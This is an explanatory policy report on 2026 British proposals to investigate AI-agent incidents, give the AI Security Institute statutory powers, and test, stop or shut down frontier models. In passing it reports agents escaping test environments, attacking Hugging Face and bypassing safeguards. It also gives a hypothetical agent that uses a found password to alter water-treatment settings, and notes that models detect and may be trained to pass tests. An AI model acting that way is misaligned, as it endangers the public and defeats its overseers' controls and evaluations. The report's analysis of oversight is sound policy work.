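The government tabled the AI clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Another change announced with it would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The change should therefore not stop British officials from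 discussing an American model with their American counterparts.

The Lords agreed to the clause at report stage on 26 October, only a week after ministers had tabled it. Two days before the debate, Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained about the lack of democratic scrutiny and said the debate was probably the only real chance to examine the clause in either House. She was wrong about the Commons, which considered the Lords' amendments four weeks later. But MPs at that stage normally debate only the other House's changes, often many of them in a few hours. No Commons committee had gone through the AI clause line by line, because the bill had left the Commons in June.

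### Whether the bill has become law

The bill was still before Parliament in early December. Parliament's list of versions shows that the government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025 and brought it back on 14 May 2026, after the new session began. The Commons held the bill's report stage on 16 June, and the Lords version is dated 17 June.

Business Quarter reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that peers were due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. The bill can go back and forth several times before the two Houses agree. The AI clause seems likely to survive because the government proposed it and has a majority in the Commons. Even after Royal Assent, ministers would need to make regulations before anyone could use the clause.

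### What the clause would allow

The clause is triggered when a system is compromised and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" is useful because investigators could begin before they knew the cause. An intruder who has stolen an agent's password can leave much the same traces as an agent that has exceeded its instructions, and finding out which was responsible can take a long investigation.

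But the clause applies only after something has gone wrong. It gives ministers no general right to examine an agent because they think it looks dangerous, or to see a model before its release. Peter Kyle's 2024 plan for compulsory testing went much further.

Once there is a trigger, the Secretary of State's powers depend on regulations. Under the clause, regulations may give the minister functions that include inspection and testing, with penalties for people who do not comply. The clause itself provides no investigators or right of entry. In Smith's reading, ministers would have "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models.

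Testing after an incident could be very valuable. A water company can hand over logs of what an agent did, but investigators may not be able to tell from them why the agent did it or whether the same model would do it elsewhere. To find out, they might need to run the model many times in a copy of the original setting, and they might also want the developer's internal test results. AISI has found that a recent model usually recognises when it is being tested, so a failure to reproduce the behaviour would not prove the model was safe.

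Regulations will also set important definitions, such as that of "oversight", which could greatly change the clause's reach. A company might be able to switch an agent off at any time while its staff read almost none of what the agent does. If that counts as a loss of oversight, a large share of companies using agents, including some frontier developers, have already lost it. If the regulations require evidence that people tried to stop an agent and failed, the clause will cover very few incidents.

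Leaving these details until later is defensible, because a definition of an AI agent written in 2026 might be out of date by 2028. But it means peers and MPs have to decide on the clause without knowing how far it will go. Peers had already objected to a smaller power of this kind elsewhere in the bill. In the UK Parliament's amendment list, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing ministers' power to change by regulation what their own reports on the regime must cover. He was following a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers.

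The clause would probably not have covered the incidents that prompted it. The summer's incidents all happened in testing or development, and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, does not run an essential British service. The cyber bill deals with the security of services in Britain, so if an agent escaped from a developer's laboratory in California, British ministers might have nothing to investigate under the bill.

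### The measures ministers plan

In its factsheet on the AI measures, updated on 3 November, the government says it does not intend to create a general framework for regulating AI. That is a fair description, since the clause is triggered by a security failure.

Narayan's October statement is the clearest indication of what ministers want from the regulations. Besides the reporting of near misses, he mentioned reducing "AI-driven risk across organisations" and making sure people understand AI incidents properly, so that they can share the lessons and prevent future harm. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". He was discussing how the bill protects health, energy and drinking water, so by "operators" he presumably meant the companies that run essential services, which would have to do most of the reporting.

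Each measure needs a consultation and then Parliament's approval. Officials also have to read the replies and draft the regulations, so the first AI regulations are unlikely before the middle of 2027 even if the bill passes in December. Ministers do not have to use the power, and a later government could leave it unused, as governments have done with many other powers to make regulations.

### Could it reach a foreign developer?

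Smith argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. She reasons that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. She includes cases where the customer has built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

The bill's supplier provisions support part of this argument. A regulator could designate a company that supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be able to disrupt the organisation's service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the country. These conditions depend on what a company supplies and what would happen if it failed. An American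 developer could plausibly meet them all if it sold a model directly to several water companies and they used it to control their treatment works.

But a regulator would have to decide this for each company individually, after giving it notice and a chance to object. A developer would not become a critical supplier just because a water company's staff used its chatbot to write emails.

The word "directly" also excludes many ordinary sales. British companies often get American models through a cloud provider, such as Anthropic's models through Amazon. The cloud provider is then the direct supplier, and the existing rules cover cloud services. Smith's weakest example is the open-weight model, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines may have no continuing relationship with the developer. It would then be hard to argue that the developer was still supplying a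 service, or that a failure of the developer's systems could interrupt the water supply.

A developer that sells businesses access to a model over the internet might also count as a cloud computing service, depending on how regulators read the definition. It would then have duties under the network and information systems rules without being designated. A developer with a large enough data centre in Britain would also have duties as the data centre's operator.

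Designation alone would not impose duties on a developer. One objection in the written evidence to the Commons committee was that critical suppliers "face designation without corresponding baseline duties", which are left to later regulations. So the clause could cover a foreign developer, and the factsheet's disclaimer does not rule that out. But Smith overstates the clause's reach when she describes it as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. Using it on a developer that is not otherwise regulated would require a designation, a suitable incident and two sets of duties that ministers have not yet written. It is also unclear whether Britain could enforce those duties against a company with no British office.

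A more modest proposal on the same gap, in Lord Clement-Jones's amendment list, would have required the government to assess, in its reports on the regime, whether "risks originating outside the regulatory perimeter" were undermining it. A good example of such a risk is a model that several regulated companies use but whose developer has no duties.

### An example: a water company's agent

Suppose an English water company supplies a million people and uses an agent built on an American model, which it buys directly from the developer. The agent is only supposed to recommend when to run the pumps. One night it finds a password in a maintenance file and uses it to change the settings at a treatment works. Staff notice four hours later and restore them, and nobody's water is affected.

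Under the present rules the company would probably not have to report this, because the water supply continued. Under the bill it probably would, if the breach was serious enough, because the agent had got into a system that controls drinking water. The company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. In England the regulator is the environment secretary, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate acts on the secretary's behalf. The company would not have to tell its customers under these rules, because that duty applies to digital and managed service providers and data centres.

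The inspectorate could use its ordinary powers to investigate the company and ask why the password was in the file, what the agent had permission to do and why nobody noticed for four hours. This would be enough for many incidents, because the most useful remedy may be to remove the agent's access to the treatment works.

Suppose, however, that the inspectorate suspects a fault in the model, which three other water companies also use. If ministers had made the necessary regulations, the AI clause would let the Secretary of State investigate, because the breach may have been due to a loss of control of an agent. The investigation could include inspecting and testing the system.

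The developer's duties would depend on whether a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier. If not, and if it was not regulated in some other way, it would probably have to do only what its contract with the water company required, though it might help anyway to protect its reputation. If it had been designated, the regulations could require it to answer questions, run tests or admit inspectors, and it could face a penalty for refusing. A regulator could also start the designation process after the incident, but notice and objections take time, and investigators need the evidence quickly.

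If the water company had downloaded the model instead, the developer would probably have no duties. The water company would have to explain the behaviour of a system it had not built and might not understand.

### AISI's role under the clause

The functions in the clause would belong to the Secretary of State. AISI would gain no power of its own and would remain a non-statutory part of government.

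AISI's staff could still end up doing some of the work. They would be an obvious choice to test an agent after a serious incident, because few others in government could do it. Officials can normally use a minister's powers in the minister's name, as the Court of Appeal set out in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* in 1943, but this ordinarily applies only to officials in the minister's own department. AISI is probably now in the Cabinet Office, whose ministers are not always secretaries of state, so the government might need a formal arrangement to lend AISI's staff to whichever department led the investigation.

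AISI's work on the government's plans for incidents involving AI agents does not depend on the bill. AISI can already advise on an incident if the company involved gives it access, and regulations under the clause might later allow its staff to demand access on the Secretary of State's behalf. The regulations would not help AISI get access to the next Claude or GPT model before release.

### The proposal for an emergency shutdown power

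Some parliamentarians wanted ministers to be able to stop a dangerous system as well as investigate it. At the bill's report stage in the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed new clause 12, which the campaign group ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems the centre used or deployed, in "an AI security or operational emergency".

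In September, peers in the House of Lords called for a "kill switch" on powerful AI systems, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

An emergency power of this kind would be useful if, for example, hundreds of agents were attacking hospitals from a British data centre. Ministers would not want to wait for the results of an investigation, and the data centre's owner might hesitate to cut off paying customers without a legal order. But Sobel's version was blunt, because one data centre can also run services for banks, shops and hospitals that have nothing to do with the emergency, and turning it off could do serious harm. His definition of an AI system was also very wide. It covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations, which includes many spam filters.

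The power would also have been limited by where the computers are. A British minister can order a data centre in Slough to turn off a model, but the same model may be running in Virginia and Oregon. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Ministers' orders would then cover more of the systems Britain depends on, but the change would take years and would not stop an attack from abroad.

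Ministers chose to focus on learning from incidents. Narayan's statement on 12 October, more than five weeks after the peers' call, did not list a shutdown power among the ways the government might strengthen the bill. He said only that ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians. The clause they tabled a week later dealt with investigating security failures.

Another power in the bill might work in some emergencies. It would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations in circumstances that an amendment from Baroness Lloyd of Effra describes as "involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). A minister might be able to use such a direction to make a data centre disconnect an AI system. That could cover an attack on the power grid, but it would be harder to justify for an expensive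 and frightening accident that didn't threaten national security.

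## What forms could a statutory footing take, and who has proposed them?

An Act could put AISI on a statutory footing just by establishing the institute and protecting its independence. A stronger Act could also create a power to demand information and access to models, a duty on developers to submit models for testing, or a power to delay or stop a release. Most published proposals go as far as compulsory testing or control over releases, and several would give the power to someone other than AISI.

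The Act's drafters would have to settle similar questions for each option, but the answers matter more to companies the stronger the powers are.

| Option | Which models and companies | Who decides | What appeal | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the institute | Only a description of AISI's field of work | Who appoints the director and sets priorities | None needed for companies | Nobody gains power over companies |
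| Require information and access | Finished models only, or also those in development; what link to Britain a company needs | Who can send a demand, and on what grounds | Against a demand that is too broad | AISI, a minister or a regulator |
| Duty to submit models | A threshold that companies can apply to themselves in advance | Who sets the threshold and says when a test is complete | Against inclusion and against penalties | A minister or regulator, with AISI as tester |
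| Delay or stop a release | The same threshold, plus the risk that justifies an order | Who weighs the risk against the cost of delay | A very fast one | A minister or regulator, or AISI if it became one |

Suppose an American developer with a London office tells AISI, three days before a model's planned release, that it will not provide the model for testing. Under present law, AISI can ask again, tell ministers, and use the model like any other customer once it is on sale.

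### An Act that only establishes the institute

The most limited Act would make AISI a separate legal body, list its functions and give it some protection from ministers. It would need to set out who can dismiss the director and whether a minister can order or forbid a particular test. It could define frontier AI loosely, because no company would be penalised for misjudging the definition. The government's January 2025 plan to strengthen AISI's voluntary role, which SCL summarised, looks like this option.

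An Act could require AISI to report refusals to Parliament. AISI still could not make a developer hand anything over, but its director could publish a refusal without asking a minister. This would be a real change, since Narayan would not tell MPs in January 2026 which companies had given early access. Some companies might agree to testing to avoid bad publicity.

The protection would depend on how the law was drafted. ARIA's Act lets ministers dissolve the agency by regulations, but not in its first ten years. Lord Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, a private member's bill (one introduced by a parliamentarian outside the government), proposed a much less secure body. It would require a minister to create an "AI Authority" by regulations but would also let the minister dissolve it by regulations. The minister would only need to consult whoever they considered appropriate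 and win a vote in each House.

Holmes introduced the bill in November 2023, three weeks after Sunak launched AISI, and it does not mention the institute. Its proposed AI authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them, monitor risks across the economy and accredit private AI auditors. Holmes told peers he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" (Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*). In June 2026 a fellow Conservative, Lord Harper, took a position fairly close to the bill's, saying he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

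The bill is too broad and too weak to serve as a frontier AI law. Ministers would have to require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI, even a hairdresser with an automated booking assistant, to appoint an AI officer. Anyone training a model would have to give the authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used, and businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems. But the bill would still allow a developer to release the most capable model in the world without showing it to the authority first.

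The Lords gave the bill its third reading on 10 May 2024 (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*), but the general election came before it could pass the Commons. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, partly in response to the government's own delay (Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*), and it had not got past first reading when that session ended. In February 2026 he was still calling for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill" (Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). When he first introduced the bill, he declared an interest as an adviser to Boston Limited, which supplies computer servers (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill Debate* (2023)), though that role gives him no obvious commercial reason to want more regulation.

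### A power to require information and access

With this power, AISI or another body could legally require a developer to hand over its internal test results, safety documents or the model itself. Developers would have no duty until they received a demand, so the Act could cover a wide range of companies without burdening most of them. But the body could not ask for a model it did not know existed.

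The hard part is defining "access". If the Act required only the access an ordinary customer has, a company could comply while withholding the helpful-only version and the details of its safeguards. The Act would also have to say whether AISI could demand a model that the company uses internally and has no plans to sell. Companies would have good reason to worry about an unlimited power, because a copy of a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be very valuable to a thief or a hostile state. AISI could do much of its testing on the developer's own computers, and the Act could make that the normal arrangement.

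Slow appeals could defeat the purpose. A company that appeals against an information notice from the Information Commissioner's Office normally does not have to answer until the tribunal has decided, but in urgent cases the office can demand an answer in as little as 24 hours. AISI would need a similar power for a model three days from release.

With an urgent power, AISI could demand the developer's test results on Friday and have them by Saturday night. It could also demand the model and start testing over the weekend. It would almost certainly not finish by Monday, and the developer could still lawfully release the model. But AISI would know what the developer had found and could warn the National Cyber Security Centre.

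AISI could reasonably hold the power to demand a model for research itself, since this is different from deciding whether anyone may sell the model. Parliament would have to either give the institute a legal identity or give the power to a minister and let AISI's staff use it.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 2026 draft, contains the most detailed access power. An inspector could enter business premises, require access to any AI system, and bring in outside experts to test it. The inspector could also forbid the company from watching or recording the tests, which is useful because a company that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them. An inspection would require reasonable suspicion of certain offences, unless the company was already subject to the draft's monitoring duties. The draft's other provisions go well beyond access.

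### A duty to submit models for testing

Under a duty to submit, developers would have to provide their models for testing without being asked. Releasing an untested model would itself break the law. Kyle's 2024 plan combined this duty with moving AISI to arm's length from government.

The threshold for testing has to be clear enough for a company to know in advance whether it is covered. Computing power is the easiest measure. ControlAI's earlier plan for AISI would require a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above the same figure. But more than a handful of companies have now passed that threshold, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computation.

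ControlAI's second threshold seems badly chosen. It would also require licences for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. A computer running at that speed would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. Roughly a hundred of the Nvidia chips that AI companies were buying in 2023 could, in theory, run at that speed. The rule would therefore cover some university computers and small firms that could not train a frontier model in any useful time.

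A capability threshold would fit the risk better, but a company may not know whether its model is over the threshold until someone has tested it. Parliament could combine this threshold with one based on computing power. Companies whose models exceed the computing threshold would have to run a first test, and the results would determine which of them must submit to a full one. Parliament would also need a rule for updates, because developers now release new versions every few weeks and a small change to a model's safeguards can matter more than a new version number.

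The Act would need a time limit for the testers too. Otherwise AISI could hold up a release indefinitely by not finishing its tests, and the duty to submit would in effect give it an unacknowledged power to stop releases. A very short limit might leave too little time for a useful test.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, has suggested barring sales of untested models. The ban would apply to foreign developers that want British customers, wherever they train their models, but it would miss models that companies give away or use only internally. Unless the law also required models to pass the test, a company could sell one that had failed.

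In September 2026, OpenAI called for British rules on the few largest developers. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that in the same month the company asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Euronews reported this as a change of position in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). It is unclear how strong a gate would be. It would be a power to stop releases if a public body decided whether a model had passed, but close to the Seoul commitments with a penalty attached if the company ran the evaluation and made that decision itself.

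OpenAI would have to follow these rules, so its support means more than a call to regulate other companies. But it would also benefit from them. It already lets AISI test its models, so compulsory testing would add fairly little to its costs while binding any rival that refuses. It also had a reputation to repair after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both urged British lawmakers to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wired story. However, supporting regulation in general commits a company to very little until there is a specific text to debate.

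The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a different kind of duty in its 20 recommendations that September. Developers, as well as the organisations that deploy AI, would have to carry out due diligence (Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Due diligence makes a company look for the risks in its own product. It could work well alongside outside testing, but it would not by itself give AISI access to a model. The committee focuses on people's rights, and another of its recommendations, a ban on AI that infers emotions, has little to do with AISI's work.

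Under a statutory duty to submit, AISI could tell a developer that a planned release would be illegal and refer the case to whoever imposes penalties, but it could not stop the release. The company might decide that beating a competitor to market was worth the fine, especially if the fine was a fixed sum of a few million pounds. A penalty based on worldwide turnover would be a much stronger deterrent.

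### A power to delay or stop a release

This power needs the most careful definition because a wrong decision could cost a company a lot of money or allow a dangerous model to be released. The Act would have to set the level of risk and the evidence needed to justify an order, and how long the order lasts. It would also have to establish whether the company must show that the model is safe or the state must show that it is dangerous. Nobody can yet demonstrate that a frontier model is safe in the way an engineer can for a bridge, so a company that had to prove safety to a strict standard might never be able to release one.

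The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies how technology affects society, raised some of these problems in August 2025. Its five tests for an AI bill included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The institute compared AI with aviation and medicines, where companies need approval before they sell. Parker (2025), a member of the institute's staff, called for AI to be "safe before sale" in the opinion piece *Great (public) expectations*.

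By July 2026 the institute had made a more definite proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). Conditions are a useful middle course between allowing a release outright and blocking it. For example, a regulator could let a company release a model only to approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or make it fix a particular safeguard first. The institute does not sell AI and gets its core funding from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, but it has argued for stronger regulation for years.

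The Tony Blair Institute was more hesitant and thought a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". It described a debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, perhaps with ministers holding powers in the meantime. Interim powers would be quicker to set up, but a minister would have to decide whether to block an American company's product, with no regulator to take the blame. The think tank has received large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which rents computing capacity to AI developers.

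ControlAI's earlier plan would give AISI itself the power to stop models. The plan would require licences for training, large-scale computing and applications built on licensed models. An application that added no significant capability would get automatic approval. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. The regulator would also ban certain capabilities, such as escaping from a test environment or improving other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds.

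The group's later draft bill is much more drastic. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment for individuals. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The same penalties would apply to deliberately automating AI research "to a substantial extent" without human approval at each important stage, which some leading developers may already be close to doing.

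Most of the powers would go to the Home Secretary, and the draft does not mention AISI. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity if he or she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. In an emergency, he or she could act even if the company had broken no rule. Each emergency direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. The draft has no appeal clause, so a company would have to ask the High Court for judicial review, in which judges normally consider whether a decision was lawful rather than its merits.

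ControlAI openly aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence and thinks extinction is a real possibility, so its draft puts a lot of weight on prohibition and little on ordinary testing. The draft would need some corrections before Parliament could use it. For instance, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

Narayan responded to calls for such a ban by saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. Breese put this to John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who thought it overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and a developer can buy licences. Copyright law is also poorly suited to controlling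 superintelligence, because it regulates what a company copies regardless of how dangerous the resulting model is.

A public petition opened in May 2025 also called for AISI to test models before release and block those that pose a threat. While the petition was open, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) listed 15 signatures and projected a final total of 84.

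AISI's options on the Friday would depend on the grounds for an order. If the regulator had to show that the model was dangerous, the developer could protect itself by refusing the test that might supply the evidence. The Act would therefore need to make refusal enough to justify a delay. AISI could then report the refusal, and the regulator could ban the developer from offering the model in Britain until the test was complete. ControlAI's draft lacks this rule, so the Home Secretary would need other evidence that the model was reaching a dangerous level, perhaps from tests of the previous version.

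Even a well-drafted order would not stop the developer from releasing the model in the United States. If the developer published the weights, people in Britain could probably download them within hours. Under ControlAI's draft, a company commits no offence through activities wholly outside the UK. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would therefore be much more exposed to prosecution under that law than a company whose research is all in California.

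### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

AISI's scientists can currently report that a result is uncertain, because no one has to act on it. An enforcer has to reach a decision and defend it. If the same people did both jobs, they might overstate their confidence to justify an order, avoid looking for problems that would force them into a dispute with a large company, or be slow to admit a flaw in a model they had already approved.

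Enforcement could also damage the tests. A company that appealed against an order would want to see how AISI had reached its result, and once the methods came out in court, developers could train models to pass. AISI would also need many more lawyers and have much more paperwork. Companies would probably become more careful about what they showed it, though how much access AISI would lose is disputed.

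British aviation separates investigation from regulation, and AI oversight could do the same. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, part of the Department for Transport, has legal powers to gather evidence after a crash, but its investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. AISI could similarly have a right of access without a power to punish anyone. The comparison is imperfect because crash investigators usually start work after an accident, while AISI aims to find risks before they cause harm.

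The main objection to separation is that a regulator without its own testers depends on what companies tell it. The American aviation regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Frontier developers similarly know far more about their models than outsiders do. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that AISI currently has the expertise but is cut off from regulatory action. A new regulator that could not understand AISI's results would leave much of that gap between expertise and action in place.

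The medicines regulator does not usually run clinical trials itself, but it can still do its job because the trials follow established methods, companies have to disclose the results, and inspectors can check the records. Frontier AI testing does not yet have such settled methods, and recent models can often detect that they are being tested. An AI regulator would therefore need at least a few people who could rerun an evaluation and notice when a company's figures looked wrong.

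Building a second full testing organisation would be wasteful, because it would compete with AISI for the same scarce researchers. It would make more sense for the regulator to commission tests from AISI and keep a small technical team of its own. The petition suggested placing AISI teams inside existing regulators, which would give regulators expertise but make the institute's independence harder to protect. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, so a later minister could combine testing and enforcement by regulations, without a new Act.

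Parliament would still have to decide what AISI must pass on to the regulator. If AISI had to share everything, developers would treat its visits as visits from the regulator, and separating the two bodies would make little practical difference. If it could keep all its findings private, the regulator might approve a model that government scientists already knew was dangerous. As a compromise, Parliament could require AISI to report only findings above a specified level of severity and let it handle the rest in confidence with the company.

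## What did the Commons business committee recommend in November 2026?

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for new laws on frontier AI, including legal powers to access models and to restrict or stop their deployment. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The committee also wants AISI to keep its voluntary cooperation with developers. Ministers do not have to accept the recommendations, and their reply is due in January 2027.

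### What the committee can make the government do

The Commons appoints the committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of the business department. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

AISI is formally outside this remit because it is probably now part of the Cabinet Office, but that has made little practical difference. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant, Cat Little, among the witnesses for the hearing on 13 October.

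A select committee can demand documents, summon witnesses and publish its findings, but it cannot change the law or give orders to ministers. Its power to summon witnesses is also limited. It does not cover ministers or members of the House of Lords, so the committee could only invite Anthropic's witness that day, Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak set up AISI. Other people who ignore a summons may be in contempt of Parliament, but the Commons last fined anyone in 1666. People outside the UK can avoid appearing by staying away, as Mark Zuckerberg did in 2018 when another committee wanted to question him about Facebook.

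By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so this reply is due by 18 January 2027, though there is no penalty for being late. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out on 14 September with the same two-month limit, and the government replied on 20 November, six days late. Ministers can reject every recommendation as long as they reply, and they often say they will consider the matter further.

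When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee launched its inquiry in October, it said it would keep the inquiry open indefinitely, track what ministers had promised and return to questions they had not answered. *Guardrails for growth* is the first report in a planned series.

### The evidence the committee heard

In September, before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which listed possible questions for the companies. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. Another was what would stop competition between companies or countries from lowering safety standards.

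Four researchers gave evidence first, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. The committee said the session included former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to the researchers' evidence.

Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports that OpenAI told the MPs "I cannot assure the committee" on the subject of rogue AI, and said that more incidents might follow. This was probably the only honest answer available, and it helped the committee, which was about to argue against relying on companies' assurances. On the same day the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual threat update, and the committee's report cites his warning that rogue actors were interested in using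 AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

Officials spoke last, and Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The two statements are consistent, and neither gave the committee much detail about the government's plans.

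The committee's argument for legislation is partly economic. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee calculates that the top of that range would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and the same arithmetic gives roughly £120 billion for the bottom. It argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that the recent incidents have damaged their trust.

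This is the weakest part of the case. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool may care much more about its error rate than about whether AISI tested the underlying model's ability to help with weapons. The security argument would hold even if AI added nothing to productivity.

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists these problems:

1. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
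2. Nobody has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. There are too few controls on training, on containment and on how companies use models internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to show evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
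8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee makes recommendations on all ten in 14 pages, so the report is more like a specification for a law than a draft.

### Access and independent verification

The committee argues that AISI needs a statutory power to access models because voluntary cooperation, though it has worked well, does not guarantee access. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI first.

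If a law gave AISI access to a company's model but not to its testing records, AISI could not verify what the company says about the model. Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused to help make a dangerous pathogen in all but one of 10,000 attempts. AISI could make its own attempts and might get a different figure. To find out why, it would need the company's records to see what the company had asked the model, what it had counted as a refusal, and whether it had tested the version it planned to release.

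A company can also limit what others learn from independent verification. On 30 November, Byrne raised with Burnham Anthropic's redaction of an outside evaluator's report. The evaluator had seen the evidence, but Anthropic still controlled how much of the report everyone else could read.

Private firms could do verification instead of AISI. The committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers, which would give these firms a large part of the work. But a firm that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason not to upset that developer. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. If private firms verify frontier models, somebody will need to check the firms, and AISI is one of the few bodies in Britain that could.

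### Safety evidence before release

A power to access models leaves most of the work to the government, which has to find their faults. The committee also wants developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

Britain already does this in some dangerous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators of offshore installations to write a "safety case", in which they identify the major hazards and argue, with evidence, that they have controlled them. The regulator has to accept the safety case before the installation can operate. The operator does the analysis because it knows the installation best, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

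A similar duty would suit frontier AI in one respect, because developers know much more about their models than anyone in government. It would also help AISI decide what to test. If a company's whole argument about biological weapons depended on one filter, AISI could spend its limited time trying to get past that filter.

The difficulty is deciding what evidence would be sufficient. In its summary, the committee calls the missing material "safety-proof evidence". If that means strict proof, no frontier model could currently pass, but a looser standard might produce long documents that change nothing.

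### Incident reporting

Compulsory reporting is the easiest recommendation to justify from the events of 2026. The committee says AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The public knows about many of these incidents because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI chose to report them, and a less open company could have kept them secret.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already raised this with the government. In a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, whether he thought they were adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In his statement to Parliament three days later, Narayan described how operators had left agents to work for hours or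 days with little or no further instruction, but he did not announce a reporting duty for developers.

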